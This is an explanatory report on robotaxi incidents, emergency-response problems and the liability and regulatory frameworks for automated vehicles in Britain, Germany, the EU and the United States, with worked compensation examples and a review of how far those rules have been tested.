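The response after the impact was much better than in the Cruise case. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until police arrived. After the 2023 Cruise collision in San Francisco, a bystander alerted the emergency services.

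### The power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. So many cars asked at once that the requests piled up, and cars waited in the road for answers, a problem that tests of a single car would miss. The outage involved no serious crash.

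Requests for help can quickly outpace the agents who answer them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten agents who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If 60 cars a minute ask for help, the queue grows by 40 every minute. After 15 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait half an hour. The cars block the city even though each one is behaving cautiously. Waymo has since given its cars information about outages so that they need to ask less often. Regulators could also require companies to show how their operations centers cope when a large part of the fleet calls at once, much as banks have to show that they could survive many customers withdrawing money at the same time.

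### Blocked fire trucks and AB 1777

San Francisco officials had complained about stopped robotaxis long before the power cut. In January 2023 the county's transport authority asked the state not to let Waymo expand commercial service across the city, citing emergency calls about cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically. That August, days after the state allowed Cruise to run a paid service around the clock, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. Activists caused some of that year's stops by putting traffic cones on the cars' hoods.

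The state legislature responded in 2024 with AB 1777, which created California's requirements for dedicated emergency lines, electronic exclusion zones and a way for officials to move a driverless car. The law had passed more than a year before the power failed in December 2025, but its requirement to answer emergency calls quickly had not yet taken effect.

AB 1777 helps firefighters deal with a car that is in the way, while NHTSA wants cars to stay out of the way entirely. In July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told companies to fix the problem, noting that crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the federal government's warning that a vehicle that cannot safely interact with crews is "a danger to the general public".

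A public demand is weaker than a rule, though NHTSA can follow it with investigations and recalls. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency was to meet developers in the following weeks and is planning a rule on driving behavior, which it hopes to finish before the presidential term ends in January 2029. Morrison wants objective tests, so that a manufacturer knows for certain whether its vehicle passes. It would be much easier to standardize a test of pulling over for a siren than one of responding to a chaotic fire scene, with hoses across the road and a firefighter waving at the car.

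### Cases outside the United States

Japan's first Level 4 shuttle, a slow vehicle in Eiheiji, touched an unattended bicycle beside its track in October 2023. Nobody was hurt, but the operator suspended the service until the following March. Investigators traced the contact to recognition software trained on too few images of bicycles without riders. The five-month suspension was easier because the service was small, and it would be much harder to stop every vehicle for that long in a city that depended on thousands of robotaxis.

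China's most influential case involved driver assistance. In March 2025 a Xiaomi car with a Level 2 highway feature switched on approached a construction zone in Anhui province at 116 km/h. By the company's account, the system warned the driver, who took over, and seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier. The crash killed three students. The following month the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such features as "autonomous driving" and tightened control over software updates.

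The advertising rule addresses a real danger, because a product's name can lead people to expect too much of it. California has a similar problem. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) describes the death in October 2026 of a 71-year-old pedestrian hit by a Tesla that was reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode. Despite its name, "Full Self-Driving" is a Level 2 system. But a better name would not have given the Chinese driver more than a few seconds to react.

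### Investigating without blame

Two federal agencies are investigating Waymo's school-bus incidents for different purposes. NHTSA, an enforcement agency, looks for a safety defect in the vehicle that would justify a recall. NTSB looks for the cause, whether or not it lies in the vehicle, and is not allowed to assign fault. Companies and public bodies with relevant knowledge take part in NTSB's inquiry as parties, which in Austin are Waymo and the school district.

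Federal law also bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages, on the theory that people speak more openly if the report cannot decide who pays. Injured people can still demand the underlying data from the company in court.

A no-blame inquiry can address more than a recall can. After the Tempe crash, NTSB sent recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, Uber and the association of state motor vehicle departments, whereas a recall would have dealt only with the cars. In Austin, NTSB could recommend changes to the training of remote agents or to the signals on the buses. The Cruise crash had no such inquiry, and the most detailed accounts came from a law firm and consultants paid by the company, both of which left safety engineering practices out of their scope.

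NTSB's main weaknesses are that it is slow and cannot enforce its recommendations. The Tempe report took 20 months. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report on the Austin incidents to take 12 to 24 months, by which time Waymo will have replaced the software many times. Arizona and NHTSA have shown since 2019 that nobody has to follow the recommendations. NTSB is therefore a poor substitute for a regulator that can take a dangerous fleet off the road within a day, as the California DMV can.

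Britain also plans to separate investigating incidents from deciding whether a car keeps its authorization. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State may appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorized vehicles, with powers to enter premises and collect evidence. Their purpose is to reduce risk, not to establish blame. The Secretary of State decides whether to suspend a car's authorization.

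This is a sensible division, but the minister who appoints the inspectors also authorizes the cars. An inspector who finds that a weak safety principle or a careless authorization led to a crash will have to criticize the department that appointed them. This can work, since Britain's air, marine and rail accident investigators already sit within the transport department and publish their own findings. The new inspectors will need the same freedom to choose their cases and publish their findings. They will have no authorized vehicles to investigate until the scheme opens.

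## Who is liable after a crash

Investigators can explain a crash without deciding who pays for it. When a human driver hits somebody, any lawsuit or prosecution is usually against the driver, and an insurer pays the damages. When no one is driving, lawmakers have to decide separately who compensates the victim, whether anyone has committed a crime, and which company answers to the regulator.

One example helps to compare the laws. A driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane at dusk and hits a cyclist riding without lights. The injuries cost 400,000 in local currency, and a court would put a quarter of the blame on the cyclist. One company operates the taxi and another built its ADS. The logs show that the software detected the cyclist in time but wrongly predicted that the cyclist would stop.

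### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain set its compensation rules before it had any driverless cars. *Part 1 Automated vehicles* (2022), which contains the liability rules of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The cyclist has to show that the taxi was driving itself and at least partly caused the crash, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can reduce the payment to account for the cyclist's own negligence, so it pays 300,000.

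The insurer can then claim from anyone who would have been liable to the cyclist, which here probably means the company that built the ADS. Unlike the cyclist, the insurer has to prove either negligence or, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If it succeeds, the company pays the 300,000. Otherwise the insurer bears the loss and will probably recover some of it by charging the operator more.

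Insurers doubt that this second stage will work smoothly. The law firm DWF argues in *Clearing the road ahead* that liability will be hard to settle without time-stamped data showing whether the car was in autonomous mode. Jess Scaife of the insurer Intact thinks motor insurers are not yet ready for these recovery disputes (Hughes, 2026, *Intact’s Scaife unpicks software liability in motor claims*). Marco Distefano of AXA Retail, quoted by Insurance Times, expects secondary legislation to determine how liability is defined. The cyclist is largely protected from these problems, though the insurer might dispute whether the taxi was driving itself.

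Private owners must also install safety-critical software updates. If an owner ignores one and the crash is a direct result, the insurer must still pay the cyclist, but it can recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows. It can also refuse to pay for the owner's own injuries if the policy excludes them.

None of this has been used yet, because the 2018 Act covers only listed vehicles and the government's web page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still showed an empty list in May 2026. According to the Department for Transport, companies that run driverless pilots must also hold a policy that covers the insurer's liability under the Act. A licensed driver is legally responsible for each Uber and Wayve car in London, so a cyclist hit by one would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

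### Britain: nobody to prosecute for the driving

Under the 2024 Act's *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the user-in-charge is immune from offenses that arise from how the car drives. They must still be sober and qualified, and they commit an offense if they switch on the self-driving feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state. Robotaxi passengers are not responsible for the vehicle's behavior, according to the government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026).

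In the example, therefore, nobody would face a charge of careless driving. The authorised self-driving entity would answer to the Secretary of State, who could suspend its authorisation. The Secretary of State could also issue a redress notice if the entity had broken a regulatory requirement and a road user had suffered as a result. According to CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, redress notices cover even "inconvenience" or "annoyance", so they could help people whom a stationary robotaxi delays but does not injure.

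Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, giving the government false safety information or withholding required information carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Senior managers who consent to the offense are also guilty of it. The offense would cover conduct like Cruise's omission of the dragging from its reports, provided that prosecutors could show the omission was relevant to safety. The company would have a defense if it could prove that it had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

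### Germany: the keeper answers for the car

German law needed fewer changes because it already made a vehicle's keeper strictly liable. The keeper is the person or company, usually the owner, that runs the vehicle for its own benefit and controls its use. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must pay if the vehicle's operation injures somebody, even without proof of fault, unless force majeure caused the accident. A software error would not qualify as force majeure, which means an extraordinary external event.

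The taxi operator is the keeper, and the cyclist can claim directly from the operator's insurer. The payment is again 300,000 after the reduction for riding without lights. The law caps strict liability for death and injury at €5 million per accident for ordinary cars and at €10 million when an automated driving function causes the harm. A victim with larger losses would have to prove fault or a product defect to recover the rest.

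Section 18 presumes that a human driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but a driverless taxi has no driver. The presumption does not apply to the technical supervisor, so the cyclist could claim from the supervisor only by proving negligence, for example that the supervisor approved a maneuver without looking at the images the car sent. The keeper's compulsory insurance also covers the supervisor, so one bad decision should not ruin an employee financially.

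When a car driving itself injures a cyclist, British and German law lead to almost the same result, but the German rule also applies to cars driven by people. In Britain, a cyclist hit by a human driver has to prove negligence, so it matters a great deal whether the software or the person was driving at the time of the crash. In Germany, the cyclist can collect from the car's keeper either way, and only the insurers, the driver and the maker need to argue about what the driving logs show.

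### The EU's new product liability rules

Victims in the EU will also have a stronger claim against the maker if the vehicle enters the market or service from 9 December 2026. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies from that date, and member states must write it into their own law by then. It expressly counts software as a product. It also covers products that a company puts into commercial use without selling them, which matters because many robotaxi companies keep the cars they build.

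A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. The directive eases that proof in several ways. If the cyclist presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence such as the crash logs, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the maker does not disclose the evidence as ordered;
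- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect is likely. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions.

In the example, the cyclist would argue that turning into someone the software had already detected is an obvious malfunction. The maker might answer that predicting what an unlit cyclist will do at dusk is hard for anyone, and that careful human drivers make the same mistake. Because the outcome is uncertain, a cyclist in Germany would normally claim from the keeper's insurer. The directive will probably matter more after the insurer has paid, because the insurer can then take over the cyclist's claim against the maker.

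Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes that defense if the defect comes from a software update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A maker may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has excluded this defense. Courts will have to decide whether a driving error that appears only after 100 million miles was discoverable, which could depend on how much simulation the maker ran.

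The directive applies only to products that enter the market or service after the new rules begin to apply, so the old rules will continue to govern many cars for years. A major software update could bring an older car under the directive, which treats a substantial modification much like a new product, but a court will have to judge whether a new version of the driving software is substantial enough.

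The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault led an AI system to cause harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal makes little difference to the German cyclist, because the keeper has to pay even without being at fault, but it matters more for a claim against someone who is neither the keeper nor the maker, such as an outside firm that supplies remote assistance.

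### The United States: someone has to be at fault

No American statute makes an insurer pay first for a robotaxi crash. In California, the cyclist's health insurer, if there is one, would probably pay the hospital and later seek repayment from any damages. The cyclist would sue the operator and the maker, and would have to prove negligence or a defective product.

Negligence is awkward to apply when nobody was driving. The cyclist could argue that the company tested the software poorly or ignored earlier incidents, but would need internal documents to prove it. A design defect claim usually depends on whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. The cyclist's expert might say that the car should have slowed whenever its prediction was uncertain. The maker's expert would reply that this would cause thousands of needless stops and some rear-end crashes.

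This can work for a claim of $400,000. If the case succeeds, the cyclist receives $300,000, and a typical contingency fee of a third leaves $200,000 before costs. For a broken wrist worth $20,000, the expert witnesses could cost more than the claim is worth, so the cyclist's bargaining power depends on how much the company wants to avoid publicity. The cyclist with the broken wrist would do much better under the British rule.

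State law also affects how much the cyclist's own mistake matters. California reduces the damages in proportion to the cyclist's share of the fault. Texas does the same, but a cyclist who is more than 50% responsible recovers nothing. In Alabama, any negligence by the victim generally defeats a negligence claim, so a cyclist riding without lights could recover nothing from that claim.

Several states have defined who counts as the driver. Florida treats the engaged automated driving system (ADS) itself as the operator, while Texas treats the owner of the ADS as the operator for the purpose of traffic law. Calling software the operator does not by itself help an injured person, because nobody can collect damages from software. Michigan's law is more useful because manufacturers that run on-demand networks assume liability for each incident in which the ADS is at fault, although the injured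 person still has to prove that fault. Virginia is among the states that have yet to settle such questions, but it is moving toward regulation, according to *Virginia Moves Toward Regulating Self-Driving Vehicles Amid Safety and Liability Concerns* (Cline, 2026).

| Law | Who pays first | What the cyclist must prove | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2018 Act | The taxi's insurer | The taxi was driving itself and at least partly caused the crash | The maker if the insurer proves a defect or negligence; otherwise the insurer |
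| Germany | The keeper's insurer | The operation of the vehicle caused the injury | The maker if the insurer proves a defect or negligence; otherwise the insurer |
| EU directive, claim against the maker | The maker | A defect that caused the injury, with help from disclosure and presumptions | The maker or its insurer |
| California | The cyclist's health insurer, if any | Negligence or a defect | The operator, the maker or both |

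The last column matters less when one company builds the ADS, runs the cars and insures itself, as the biggest robotaxi companies largely can, because that company pays whichever legal theory succeeds. The division between maker and operator will matter more if carmakers buy driving systems from suppliers, or if private owners have cars that drive themselves.

### When the car hands back control

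Liability is harder to assign for private cars, because control can pass between the software and a person seconds before a crash. British law is the most explicit about this. A transition demand starts a period during which the person must prepare to drive and the car must keep driving safely. The Act leaves the length of this period to regulations, and the table assumes ten seconds.

| Situation | Can the person be guilty of a driving offense? |
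|---|---|
| The car runs a red light with no demand pending | No |
| The car runs a red light six seconds after a demand | No |
| The person takes over after seven seconds and at once hits someone because the car had left them badly placed | Only if they drove less well than a careful and competent driver would have in that position |
| The person never responds, and the car runs a red light after 12 seconds | Yes, unless the car failed in its duty to deal safely with a missing response |

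The last row is less harsh than it looks, because a driver who raises enough evidence that the car failed in that duty keeps the immunity unless prosecutors disprove the point beyond reasonable doubt. But the driver must first prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, if they claim the ten seconds had not run out, prove that too. The best evidence for both is the car's log, which the company is likely to hold. The Act allows regulations to require companies to share information with public authorities and with private businesses such as manufacturers and insurers. The regulations should also give accused drivers their own logs.

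German law sets no fixed period for taking over. A person using a Level 3 function may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer operate properly. If a crash follows, section 18 presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver shows otherwise, for instance by showing that the car gave no warning. The keeper still pays the victim, so the driver's fault matters mainly for the driver's own liability and any prosecution.

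Experiments suggest that some people who try to comply will miss a short deadline. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control in situations that were not urgent. Regulation No. 157 allows an automated lane-keeping system to begin an emergency stop ten seconds after an unanswered demand. Since the car then has to stop safely by itself, a slow response need not cause a crash. But if the law also treats the person as the driver after ten seconds, it makes someone criminally responsible who may be reacting normally. A period based on the slowest tenth of ordinary drivers would be fairer, although the car would have to detect problems earlier.

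### The Florida judgment against Tesla

American courts have decided few cases about driving software, and the largest award concerns driver assistance. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that Tesla argued the distracted driver was entirely at fault.

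In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company had to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The $42.6 million is Tesla's third of about $129 million in total compensation. McGee was responsible for the other $86 million or so, which few private drivers could pay and which Florida law does not make Tesla cover. A rule that makes the insurer pay first and argue about shares later avoids leaving victims with this gap.

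In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so the award is not final.

The business groups that support Tesla's appeal, including a trade association of insurers, argue that the verdict creates a new duty to fit safety features that other carmakers did not use. Manufacturers do need to know what the law requires, but American courts have long held that an industry's usual practice does not settle what is reasonable, since a whole industry can be careless. Tesla also had specific warning. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that carmakers limit such features to the conditions they were designed for and find better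 ways to check that drivers are paying attention.

The objection to the punitive damages is stronger, because $200 million is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applies that limit to Tesla's $42.6 million share, the total falls to about $170 million. If it uses the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the award stands. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, also filed a brief for Tesla.

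One verdict is weak evidence of what juries will usually do. Tesla won two earlier Autopilot trials in California in 2023, and most claims settle before trial. The Florida verdict does show that a company can share liability for a Level 2 system even when the driver has clearly behaved badly. It is little help in predicting verdicts about driverless taxis, because a jury would have no inattentive driver to hold responsible for the other 67%.

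### The safety driver in Tempe, and cases without drivers

Criminal liability has so far fallen on individuals. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis to charge Uber over the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, but in 2020 a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

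The conviction is defensible because the driver was watching a television show. But it doesn't address most of what the NTSB found, such as the software's one-second delay before braking and Uber's failure to check on its safety drivers. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they only partly control. An online experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, gives the idea some support. Participants blamed an automated car less when a person had also made a mistake than when the car alone was at fault. The effect may be smaller in court, where jurors hear days of evidence.

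As of December 2026, no American jury appears to have decided a claim for a crash caused by a driverless car. A woman dragged by a Cruise car in San Francisco settled for a reported $8 million to $12 million. In June 2025 a cyclist sued Waymo, alleging that a passenger opened a stopped car's door into her path and that the car's warning feature failed. General Motors settled a motorcyclist's claim in 2018 after accepting in its court papers that its automated car had to use reasonable care. That concession matters more than the settlement because the company did not argue that only a human can drive carelessly.

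Settlements pay victims sooner, but they create no precedent and their terms are usually secret. Regulators and rival developers can learn almost nothing from them about which designs courts would consider unsafe.

### Should makers pay?

The main argument for making the manufacturer pay is that only the manufacturer can fix the software. Suppose a better prediction model would cost $5 million and prevent 20 injuries a year like the cyclist's, at $300,000 each. A manufacturer that pays for those injuries would save $6 million in the first year, so it has a reason to build the model. If insurers pay and cannot recover the money, the manufacturer saves nothing directly and has only an indirect incentive, for instance if insurers charge more to cover its cars.

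But lawyers have worried for years that liability could delay cars that would save lives. A carmaker that cuts deaths from 100 to 20 can be sued by the families of the 20 people who died, and gets no credit in court for the 80 who survived. Chen and colleagues trace this debate to Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor, who predicted in 2012 that product liability law would need reform. In 2017 the law professor Mark Geistfeld proposed judging a self-driving system by its overall performance. Under his proposal, a maker that had shown in advance that its cars were much safer than human drivers, and had warned buyers of the remaining risk, would generally not be liable for the design when a properly working car crashed.

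Geistfeld's proposal gives makers a reason to test thoroughly, but it depends on a demonstration that test mileage alone cannot provide before launch. It could also excuse a repeated, fixable mistake, such as passing school buses, because the fleet's overall record was good. Koopman and the law professor William Widen would instead hold the computer driver to the same duty of care as a human one and make the manufacturer liable for its negligence. The cyclist would have to show only that a careful human would have avoided the crash, without proving what was wrong with the software. This seems the better rule for American courts, since juries already make that judgment about human drivers. Its weakness is that victims of crashes no human could have avoided would get no compensation, even if the software could easily have done better.

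Others would move the cost into a common fund. In 2019 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed that once highly automated vehicles make up a quarter of registered vehicles, their manufacturers should pay for all bodily injuries arising from the vehicles' use, whether or not a defect was involved. Victims would give up most lawsuits in return, much as injured employees do under workers' compensation. New Zealand goes further. Since the 1970s, a public fund there has compensated people for accidental injuries of all kinds, and the law has largely barred them from suing for damages.

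The main worry about such funds is that people take less care when they do not pay for the harm they cause. Evidence from human drivers is mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American states that had limited drivers' liability through no-fault insurance and estimated that these laws raised traffic deaths by about 10%. David Loughran of RAND had found no such effect in 2001. Neither result applies easily to a company with thousands of cars, because a fleet operator can calculate what each type of crash costs, while a driver may not think about liability at all. A fund for automated vehicles could preserve the incentive to prevent crashes by charging each company according to its own injury record, though it would need mileage data that the federal government does not collect.

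### What insurers expect to pay

Premiums should show whether insurers expect automated cars to cost them less, but few prices are public. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge about half as much per mile when a Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" feature was on. The offer shows that one insurer will risk money on a Level 2 system, though it may partly be a way to win customers.

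An underwriter in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) warns that lower injury rates may not reduce what robotaxi companies lose in American courts. After a crash with an ordinary driver, the victim can often collect little beyond the limit of the driver's policy, while a large technology company can pay whatever the jury awards, including a "nuclear" verdict, which is usually one above $10 million.

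In the Swiss Re study, Waymo had about 24 fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have had. If an average claim cost $50,000, that would save roughly $47,000 per million miles. A single $50 million verdict would cancel the savings from about a billion miles, which is more than five years of driving at the pace of Waymo's fleet in the first half of 2026. The underwriter's fear is therefore reasonable if such verdicts come every year or two, and exaggerated if they come once a decade. There have been no verdicts yet against a driverless fleet, so nobody has the data to say how often they will come.

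A robotaxi company might respond to the risk of a very large award by driving more cautiously, as liability is meant to encourage, or by settling every serious claim in secret. Such awards are less likely in Britain, where courts rarely grant punitive damages and judges rather than juries set compensation. British insurers do not know how often they will recover their payouts from makers. If they rarely do, operators will pay for makers' mistakes through their premiums, and an operator that buys its driving system from another company will need a contract that lets it recover that cost from the supplier.

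## Whether the frameworks themselves have been tested

Nobody knows how well Britain's rule that insurers pay first works, because it has never applied to any car. Critics say most of the rules on automated driving are also theory that nobody has checked against events on the road.

### The criticism

*A Review of Legal Considerations and Liability Allocation*, by Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues, calls the main liability models "well-theorized" but reports "little empirical research" on how they affect road users, manufacturers' spending on safety or the number of crashes. The review covers 45 studies selected from 608 database records, many of which offer economic models instead. In one, by Dawid and colleagues, manufacturers that bear more of the liability invest more in safety, but their cars cost more and fewer people buy them. This prediction is sensible, but it depends on the model's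 assumptions about buyers and manufacturers.

Chen and colleagues argue more broadly that the technology has advanced faster than ethical agreement, regulation and safety data, and they call for multi-year studies of commercial fleets in different places. Their point about safety data is somewhat dated, because their main crash figures cover 7.14 million driverless miles and Waymo had driven more than 20 times as far by the end of 2025.

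*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) states that research on AI ethics had "focused almost exclusively on theory", and its case study of five companies found a gap between research and practice. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026), a review of the technology, reports that trials on real roads "consistently reveal gaps" in regulation. According to *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), governments often choose non-binding guidelines when they are unsure how a rule would affect research and the market.

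"Untested" can mean that no company has used a rule, no authority has enforced it, or nobody has shown that it makes roads safer. The evidence is quite different for each.

### Which rules companies have used

The table lists approvals and permits on the public record. Approvals under the EU's 2022 regulation are harder to count because each member state's authority issues its own.

| Rule | Known use |
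|---|---|
| Britain, list of automated vehicles under the 2018 Act | None by June 2026 |
| Britain, driverless passenger permit, open since May 2026 | No operator in London had finished the first stage by early September |
| Germany, 2021 law on driverless vehicles | Driverless parking in one garage, plus permits for test vehicles |
| UN Regulation No. 157, Level 3 lane keeping | Mercedes and BMW, which have both since dropped their systems |
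| China, national pilot of 2023 | Two Level 3 models |
| California, driverless deployment permit, since 2018 | Three companies, of which Waymo appears to be the only one still active |
| United States, exemptions from vehicle standards | Nuro and Zoox |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | None possible before 2027 |

Britain's 2018 list is the clearest example of an unused rule. DAC Beachcroft's note *Automated vehicles* confirmed in June 2026 that the list was still empty. The most likely reason is that no maker had a suitable car ready to sell, so the empty list is poor evidence against the rule. But the empty list also means that no insurer has yet disputed whether a car was driving itself, and such disputes would show where the wording fails.

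The driverless passenger permit is too new to judge. Its regulations took effect on 15 May 2026, and Uber and Wayve started their London service on 3 September under the older private-hire rules, which require a driver in the seat. A Bloomberg reporter cited by Popa took an early ride and said the driver's hands still hovered over the steering wheel. Transport for London has not yet published its guidance on consent, so a company that wanted paying passengers in 2026 had good reason to use the older rules.

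BMW and Mercedes used the European rule for Level 3 driving, then gave up on their products. BMW introduced its system in 2024 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h and planned to drop it with the redesign of its 7 Series in April 2026, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Mercedes had already stopped offering its own. BMW's option cost €6,000 and "never moved beyond novelty status" for most buyers, in the view of TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026). BMW cites weak demand and is still developing the technology, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). In November, *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, still described both companies as having left Level 3 for the time being.

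Competition from Level 2 is a better explanation for the retreat than the rule's speed limit, which the UN had raised to 130 km/h before BMW's system went on sale. S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes a supervised BMW system that allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the cost. That system also leaves the customer responsible for the driving, which suits the manufacturer. Mercedes and BMW showed that a manufacturer can pass the tests in Regulation No. 157, but very few cars ever drove under it, too few to show whether its cut-in formula prevents crashes.

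In California, by contrast, companies have used the testing permits heavily but the final permit very little. Holders of testing permits drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver, according to the California State Assembly. Dozens of companies have tested there, but only three have ever received a permit for driverless commercial service, and a fourth holds one for a Level 3 car. All three driverless permits predate the test-mileage thresholds of April 2026, so California's current route into service is nearly as untried as Britain's.

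### How often authorities have enforced them

The California State Assembly counts only two DMV actions against manufacturers since the state began allowing testing: the Cruise suspension and one involving Pony.ai. Pony.ai lost its permit after its test car hit a road divider in October 2021. The DMV reinstated the permit in late 2022 on condition that a safety driver was on board, suspended it again over problems with the company's test drivers, and restored it at the end of that year. Pony.ai later moved its operations out of California. By that account, the DMV intervened at least three times against the two companies.

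The DMV acted against two companies in twelve years, then ordered Waymo off the freeways in November 2026, about seven months after gaining the power to restrict a fleet. Officials may find it easier to impose a limited restriction than to shut a company down, but Waymo's fleet is also much larger than any the DMV had dealt with before. One order is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

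Federal recalls are more common. Companies have recalled driving software at least six times:

- Pony.ai, for the fault behind its 2021 crash, in three cars
- Cruise, after the dragging in 2023 and again in August 2024 for needless hard braking
- Waymo, for its behavior around school buses and in freeway construction zones
- Avride, for unsafe lane changes

The recall is therefore the best-tested tool in American regulation of automated driving, although Congress created it decades earlier for mechanical defects. NHTSA's recall query into Waymo's school-bus fix is also a rare case of a regulator checking whether its own remedy worked.

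Enforcement counts are hard to interpret alone, since a regulator may act rarely because companies obey the rules or because it misses violations. The California DMV probably missed a good deal before companies had to report stopped robotaxis. The police notices that began in July 2026 should help. If officers report hundreds of alleged offenses in a year and the DMV demands no changes, the public will at least be able to ask why.

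Regulators elsewhere have had little to enforce. Britain has no authorized vehicles, and in Japan the operator of the Eiheiji shuttle suspended the service itself. Germany has banned weighing lives by age or sex since 2021, but no authority appears to have accused a company of breaking the ban. Vehicles hardly ever have to choose between lives, so an authority would struggle to discover a breach from crashes and would have to inspect the software or run simulated dilemmas.

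### Whether any rule has made roads safer

Neither Roussou and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues describe a study comparing crash rates before and after a rule on automated driving, or between states with different rules. Official figures tend to measure the burden of complying with rules. NHTSA's estimate of the hours companies spend on crash reports, for example, does not measure how many crashes the reports prevent.

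The federal crash totals are a poor way to compare state rules because they mostly reflect how far the cars drove in each state. Companies have reported far more crashes in California than in Arizona or Texas, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) contrasts California's strict testing rules with the more permissive rules in the other two states. A fairer comparison uses one company's crash rates, as in this table of Waymo's injury crashes, which uses the company's own human benchmarks.

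| City | State approach when Waymo launched | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Written statement | 0.56 | 71% lower |
| Austin | Light rules, no permit | 0.52 | 84% lower |
| San Francisco | Permits | 0.67 | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | Permits | 0.86 | 65% lower |

Waymo's vehicles crash less per mile in the two permissive states, but its best and worst results relative to local human drivers are both in California. These results show no pattern that supports either permissive or stricter regulation.

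Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because Waymo runs much the same software everywhere. If California's reviews led the company to fix a fault, its cars in Phoenix would improve too, and a comparison of the two states would show no benefit from California's rules. November's freeway order also had effects outside California.

Companies also choose where to launch. In *Autonomous Vehicles in the Traffic Ecosystem*, a review of 51 studies, Butilă, Voinea and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to treat policy and deployment choices as "endogenous to outcomes", meaning that the conditions that affect crash rates also affect which rules a place adopts and which companies go there. For example, Arizona's wide, dry streets may partly explain Waymo's good safety record there.

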